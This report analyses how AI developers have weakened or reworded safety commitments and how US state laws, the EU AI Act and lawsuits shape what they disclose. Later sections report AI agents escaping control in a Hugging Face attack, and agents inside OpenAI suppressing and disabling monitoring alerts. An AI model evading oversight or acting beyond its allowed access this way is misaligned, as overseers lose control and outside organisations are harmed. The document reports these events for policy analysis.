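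Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. This mostly failed, because the thresholds were much more ambiguous than the company had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing them does not show that the risk is high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models are also available by the time such a trial ends.

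Anthropic gave two other reasons. The first was that the US federal government had turned towards competitiveness and growth and had made little progress on safety. The second was that safeguards above ASL-3 might be impossible without collective action, although Anthropic had been able to put the ASL-3 safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost. It cited RAND's finding that "SL5" security, meant to stop the most capable state attackers, is "currently not possible".

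That illustration is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic could have set a standard short of SL5. The old policy left its higher levels largely undefined, and in version 3.0 Anthropic itself recommends that the industry adopt security roughly at SL4, one level below SL5, even for AI that could automate research. Anthropic wrote that it considered definitions that would have made compliance easy but rejected them because they would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It preferred to change the policy openly before its models reached the higher levels.

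Its main argument is still that if one developer paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. It adds that the paused developer could no longer do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". It also reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators.

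The argument may be true, but every developer can use it. If each continues because the others will, none pauses, even those that would have preferred to. Version 3.0 partly accounts for this with the promises, described earlier, to delay when Anthropic has a clear lead or when all its closest competitors have contained the risk. Anthropic also promises to make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is much better and Anthropic could copy it at similar cost, but it will not necessarily delay anything to do so.

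None of these promises would make Anthropic delay if it had a strong competitor with weak safeguards. thezvi considers this the most likely situation and expects Anthropic to proceed if it thinks its own safeguards are sufficiently better.

### Were promises broken?

thezvi argues that the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. He also objects that nothing in the new policy automatically stops the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic must make a "strong argument" for safety in some situations, but Anthropic decides whether its own argument is strong. He worries, too, that a company with no obligation to pause will stop maintaining the practical ability to do so.

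Anthropic can reply that it always called the policy a living document. Anyone who read it should have expected changes to the tests, the deadlines and perhaps the thresholds. Readers had much less reason to expect that Anthropic would remove the consequence of crossing a threshold, since that consequence distinguished the policy from a statement of good intentions. The charge of a broken promise is therefore largely fair, although careful readers should have known from the footnote on competitors that Anthropic would not pause in every case.

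There is a good argument that the old pledge had become harmful. If a company must do something it considers impossible once it admits that a model has crossed a threshold, its staff have a strong reason to conclude that the model has not crossed it. A company can be more candid in a risk report that has no automatic consequences. thezvi accepts this benefit, though he dislikes the lack of any power to block a release.

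Some pressure remains, because Anthropic still has to make expensive plans and meet stricter review requirements if a model crosses the threshold for automated research. A promise the company did not intend to keep would also have misled the public more with each new model.

The new goals will be useful only if they are hard to reach. By April 2026 Anthropic had met two of them by launching a set of ambitious security projects and completing an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. A company can do both without making anything safer, though Anthropic did replace the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves. The later goal of beating its bug bounty participants was a better test.

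Version 3.0 improves disclosure. Readers now get regular risk reports, and the first two came out less than six months apart. But readers can no longer point to a rule and ask why Anthropic has not paused. The reports are a poor substitute for a promise to stop if nobody who receives them has the power to act.

### OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

Ten months earlier, in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI had reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the risks had changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. This exception resembles the footnote in Anthropic's old policy. OpenAI added it while keeping its thresholds, whereas Anthropic later removed the general obligation. In the April 2025 revision, OpenAI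 also stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk under the framework and left it to other company policies.

OpenAI has also abandoned a commitment of resources. In July 2023 it promised a new "superalignment" team a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far, to be used over four years. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders resigned. The promise had a number and a deadline, but outsiders could not see how much computing power the team received, so they could not have noticed a shortfall while the team existed.

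Google's 2018 AI Principles listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 it published new principles without the list, citing global competition for leadership in AI. Google DeepMind made a smaller change when it removed the figure "2x" from a research threshold, but this affected safety assessments more directly because the old wording had given readers something to measure.

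The best-documented change at Meta is that it discloses less detail about its chips, which concerns the company's resources more than the safety of its models.

xAI promised in a draft of February 2025 to publish its final safety framework within three months. It took six, and the final version dropped the draft's thresholds after Grok 4 had exceeded some of them. Of all these changes at AI developers, this most resembles the behaviour of the health plans, because an unfavourable result came before the loss of the standard that exposed it. The order of events does not prove why xAI made the change.

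### Four ways to disclose less

"Backtracking" covers several kinds of change, which have different causes and require different methods to detect. A company can stop publishing something, or keep publishing it but include fewer facts. It can reword a promise so that it demands less or is harder to check. It can also replace one kind of promise with another, and readers may then lose in one respect and gain in another.

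| Change | Case | Incentive it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | Health plans withdraw their scores, 1998–99 | Hiding poor results where silence costs little |
| Stopping | Companies end quarterly earnings forecasts | Poor performance, despite the penalty from investors |
| Stopping | American banks leave the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, 2024–25 | Political and legal pressure |
| Stopping | Google drops its list of prohibited uses, 2025 | Competition, by Google's own account; possibly new customers |
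| Thinning out | Meta no longer gives its number of chips | Commercial secrecy |
| Rewording | Anthropic excludes sophisticated insiders, May 2025 | A revised view of the threat, or a standard that was hard to meet |
| Rewording | OpenAI adds an exception for competitors' releases, April 2025 | Fear of losing ground to less careful rivals |
| Rewording | xAI drops the thresholds in its draft, August 2025 | Possibly an unfavourable result; xAI gave no reason |
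| Replacing | Anthropic exchanges its pledge to pause for reports and goals, February 2026 | The cost of pausing alone |

Readers can easily see when a company has left an alliance or a score is missing from a public list. They are much more likely to miss a reworded promise, because the document stays online under the same title, and Zhu found that companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. The date of a change is often the best clue to the company's incentive. A company that loosens a rule long before it applies may have learned something about the risk. If it loosens the rule within weeks of the rule becoming burdensome, or soon after breaking it, readers have more reason to suspect that the burden motivated the change.

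By this test, version 3.0 falls somewhere in between. Anthropic changed the policy before its models had reached the levels at which a pause seemed likely, but it already expected the requirements at those levels to be very hard to meet. The risk reports it introduced could also become burdensome over time. The policy lists the subjects each report must cover but lets the company decide how much detail to give, so Anthropic could keep to its schedule while telling readers less. A shorter report would not necessarily be worse, so readers would have to compare it closely with the previous one to find out what had been removed.

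## How do laws and lawsuits change what companies disclose?

Since 1 January 2026, California has required large AI developers to publish a safety framework, so they can no longer choose to stop publishing one. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, SB 53, on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's summary, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect later. All three states tell companies which subjects to cover but let them decide most of the detail.

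### What companies must now publish

SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), deals only with catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime committed without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades the control of its developer or user.

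SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework on ten subjects, including their capability thresholds, their safeguards and the risks of using models internally. If a developer makes a material change to its framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. xAI explained none of the four revisions that Zhu examined, but it would have to justify any material change to a framework that SB 53 covers.

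SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, including the results and how much outside evaluators took part. They can do this in a system card. In 2025, Google and OpenAI justified late or missing system cards by citing their own labels for the releases, such as "experimental". SB 53 instead uses legal definitions to determine which releases count, though these leave some room for argument. For example, a release does not count if its primary purpose is to let outsiders develop or evaluate the model.

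The company still chooses its own thresholds, and could set them very high and still comply. The final text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a framework to describe "in detail" how a company handles each subject, while California requires only a description of the company's approach. New York also lets a new state office write further rules, which could eventually require more specific information.

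Much of a typical system card remains voluntary, including tests for bias, child safety and everyday jailbreaks. Full test results, marked-up copies of revised policies and public reports on unreleased models are also voluntary. These laws probably don't cover makers of smaller models, such as the image generators released without system cards.

### What only officials see

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. In New York, developers need the state office's agreement to use a different schedule.

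An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have made assessments of internal models public. Late amendments made these assessments confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Anthropic therefore went further than California law requires when it described its unreleased Model 2 in a public risk report.

Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the California office within 15 days of discovering it. New York allows 72 hours (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Both states require a report to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These reports are exempt from public-records laws. Starting in 2027, California will publish only anonymous, combined information about them once a year.

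SB 53 defines an incident narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The Hugging Face attack caused no reported injuries and began in a cybersecurity test, so it is debatable whether OpenAI had to report it. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to publish its account of the attack.

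### Outside audits and protection for employees

A draft of California's law, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would also have required developers to have an annual outside audit from 2030, a date chosen to give the auditing industry time to grow. The final law only requires them to describe how they use outsiders and how far outsiders were involved. As under the Seoul commitments, a company could apparently comply by disclosing that it used none.

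Of the three states, only Illinois requires an independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The audits are annual and start in 2028. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version than the one enacted, bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. It also bars the developer from making payment depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may forbid copying or require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

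Under these rules the developer still picks and pays its auditor. The auditor must judge whether the developer substantially complied with the law and assess its internal controls, but does not have to rerun tests of dangerous capabilities. Certification of management systems under Responsible Care had no discernible effect on chemical companies' emissions, which is a reason to expect only modest results from these audits. But unlike those certificates, the Illinois reports must publicly describe material failures.

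Employees provide another check. SB 53 forbids retaliation against staff responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report what they reasonably believe is a serious danger or a violation to certain people, including the state's attorney general, federal authorities and some of their own superiors, but not outside evaluators. Staff who share information with an evaluator without permission would therefore need protection from another law. OpenAI accused three dismissed researchers of doing roughly this.

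California's SB 53 already requires an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates to the employee, though Davis Wright Tremaine lists this among the improvements Illinois made on that law. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions.

### Europe requires more, mostly in private

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026. If a model's training used more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the American threshold, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk, meaning it could cause large-scale harm. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office.

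A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, offers companies a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories give the AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model, but they have to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, so the office may learn much more than the public does. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is about as safe as one already assessed or the company has searched and found nobody suitable.

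| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Registration from 1 January 2027, frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 (engrossed text) | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |
| Public | Framework; summary of risk tests at release | As in California, with the framework "in detail" | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | Summary of training data; safety summaries where necessary |
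| Officials only | Internal-use summaries; incidents within 15 days | Internal-use summaries; incidents within 72 hours | Internal-use summaries; incidents within 72 hours | Full framework and model reports; serious incidents |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Annual audit of compliance | Outside evaluators under the code, with exceptions |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

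The Illinois penalties come from another law firm's summary, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. New York's penalties were once ten times higher, up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million in less than half an hour, whereas 3 per cent of its revenue is $600 million. The American fines may still matter, because a state has to say publicly what the company did wrong.

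### Bills on assessors and federal law

Two California bills from 2025 deal with outside assessors. As first drafted, SB 813 would let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and developers of certified models would gain a defence against some lawsuits over harm. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to register with the state and follow rules on conflicts of interest. Neither bill became law that year. The legal defence in SB 813 would give companies a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to choose the most lenient certifier.

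Congress had passed no comparable law by September 2026. One Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would require developers to take part in a federal testing programme before releasing advanced systems. A federal law could also weaken state laws such as SB 53, which does not apply where federal law overrides it. According to IAPP, an executive order already seeks to limit state AI laws through Department of Justice lawsuits and cuts to federal broadband funding.

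### How a voluntary statement can become binding

SB 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and the state can fine those that don't. If a developer promises in its framework to test every six months, skipping a round breaks the law even though no law requires tests at that interval. The developer can still change the promise to twelve months if it publishes the new version with a justification. A promise to "consider" testing is much harder to break, so the rule gives developers an incentive to use vague wording.

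Anthropic addresses SB 53 in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The law may still apply to the policy, because SB 53 defines a framework as documented protocols for managing, assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, which seems to describe the policy as well. A court might decide that Anthropic's label does not determine whether the law applies.

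SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, including those in blog posts and voluntary risk reports. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic's disputed claim that AI was "not yet" doubling the speed of its research would be a hard case, because it matched the company's best estimate at the time.

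Enforcement of these rules is limited. Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can seek fines, and only against large developers, although the law also forbids smaller frontier developers to mislead. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that Illinois and New York expressly rule out private lawsuits for violations. California does not expressly bar them, and it lets employees sue over retaliation.

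Older consumer-protection laws, which SB 53 leaves in place, cover more kinds of statements and allow stronger remedies than SB 53 does. Florida, for example, has sued OpenAI and Sam Altman under its law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. The state alleges that the company concealed serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressed internal safety warnings, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The Attorney General bases the allegations about OpenAI's public statements on personal knowledge and all others on "information and belief". Published assurances are useful to plaintiffs because proving that a company made them doesn't require internal records.

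The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a similar national ban on deceptive practices. In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, though an investigation can end without charges.

### California's case against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that the company created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bars unfair or fraudulent business practices. No court has tested these allegations.

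The deception claim depends on a contrast between OpenAI's assurances and what happened. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), Bonta's office says OpenAI assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict controls and constant oversight, and alleges that the company meanwhile ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. The office also says the attack lasted more than two days and was one of at least 80 cyber incidents. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in an exploitable environment.

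Bonta also uses OpenAI's later disclosures to argue that the company's assurances about safety were deceptive. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) describes two of them. In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they grow more capable.

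He also accuses OpenAI of secrecy. The Vanguard USA, citing CyberScoop, reports that according to the complaint, the company responded to subpoenas mainly with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted messages. His office says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing but has not answered detailed questions about those incidents.

OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address misbehaviour by its models. He cited OpenAI's technical report, an independent report it had commissioned and published, and stronger safeguards. He also said OpenAI had notified the affected organisations and would continue to work with Bonta's office.

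OpenAI's reply is relevant to whether it has been candid since July, but it does not directly answer the claim that its earlier assurances were false. A company can be open about a failure after misleading people about its risk. The accusation of deception will depend heavily on the exact wording and date of each assurance, and on what OpenAI knew at the time.

Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct he describes. Those remedies could cost the company far more than the $1 million per violation available under SB 53.

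### The White House Accord

The federal government has chosen a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

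The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, with an internal team checking that monitoring and an independent board committee overseeing it. They also agreed to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator" who would assess whether the controls are "operating as intended". The conservative news outlet The Western Journal quotes the text at length in *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

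In principle, checking whether controls work is more useful than checking only whether a company followed its procedures. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not name a common auditor or a single testing method. The accord also lacks the rules on payment and publication that Illinois legislators wrote for their audits. Each signatory can settle these terms in its own contracts, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done with their evaluators.

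The accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps" later. Their promises could still matter in court before that happens. For example, they agreed to ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. If a company repeats that assurance to customers while knowing its controls have failed, a state could try to use the statement as evidence of deception.

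### Do companies publish more than the law requires?

A disclosure law could make the companies that publish least disclose more, while the others continue to go beyond what it requires. California's legislators hoped for this. They wrote in SB 53 that leading developers already published frameworks but that reporting was inconsistent, and they encouraged companies to go beyond best practice. But fear of lawsuits could instead make the most open companies cut back to the legal minimum, since anything more they publish might later be used as evidence against them.

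Anthropic's publications since January 2026 contradict the prediction that companies will cut their disclosures to the legal minimum. It began publishing regular risk reports in 2026, although SB 53 requires only summaries when it releases a model. Its August report disclosed that its weapons filters had failed on contractor platforms. SB 53's ban on misleading statements gave Anthropic another reason to correct its February risk rating, although its own policy already committed it to report such changes.

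SB 53 requires developers to describe the character of each redaction, and justify it, in documents they publish to comply with the law. Since July, Anthropic's voluntary policy has also required it to disclose every redaction in its risk reports. The law may have prompted this change, but so may METR's reviewers, who were examining redactions at the time.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic moved in the other direction by removing its general pledge to pause, less than eight weeks after SB 53 began requiring companies to follow their own frameworks. An absolute pledge had become riskier to keep in writing, so the removal fits the prediction that liability makes companies promise less. But Anthropic gave other reasons, and nothing it has published shows that SB 53 caused the change.

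The evidence is weaker for companies that used to disclose less. OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, but published a candid one for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in 2026. The newer models are much more powerful, so OpenAI might have published a card for them without the law. It also faced pressure from the press and from rivals' pledges after the Hugging Face attack, so the law's effect is hard to isolate. A better test would compare the same items in each developer's cards before and after January 2026, and include similar companies that the law does not cover.

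Most of these documents also predate California's suit, so they are not evidence of how companies will write now that a state has used their own publications against them. The effect may depend on whether concealing an incident is riskier than reporting it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company gains 5 points of goodwill by reporting an incident but has a 10 per cent chance of being sued and losing 100. Reporting then loses it 5 points on average, so it stays silent if doing so carries no risk. But if there is a 20 per cent chance that the incident leaks and a court imposes the same loss for hiding it, silence loses 20 points on average, and reporting is the better choice.

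Bonta's accusations cite both what OpenAI disclosed and what it withheld, so the company has reason to fear either choice. A cautious lawyer could most easily remove general assurances, such as a claim of constant oversight, and the public would lose little without them. Incident reports are more valuable to readers, and none of the three state laws requires developers to publish them.
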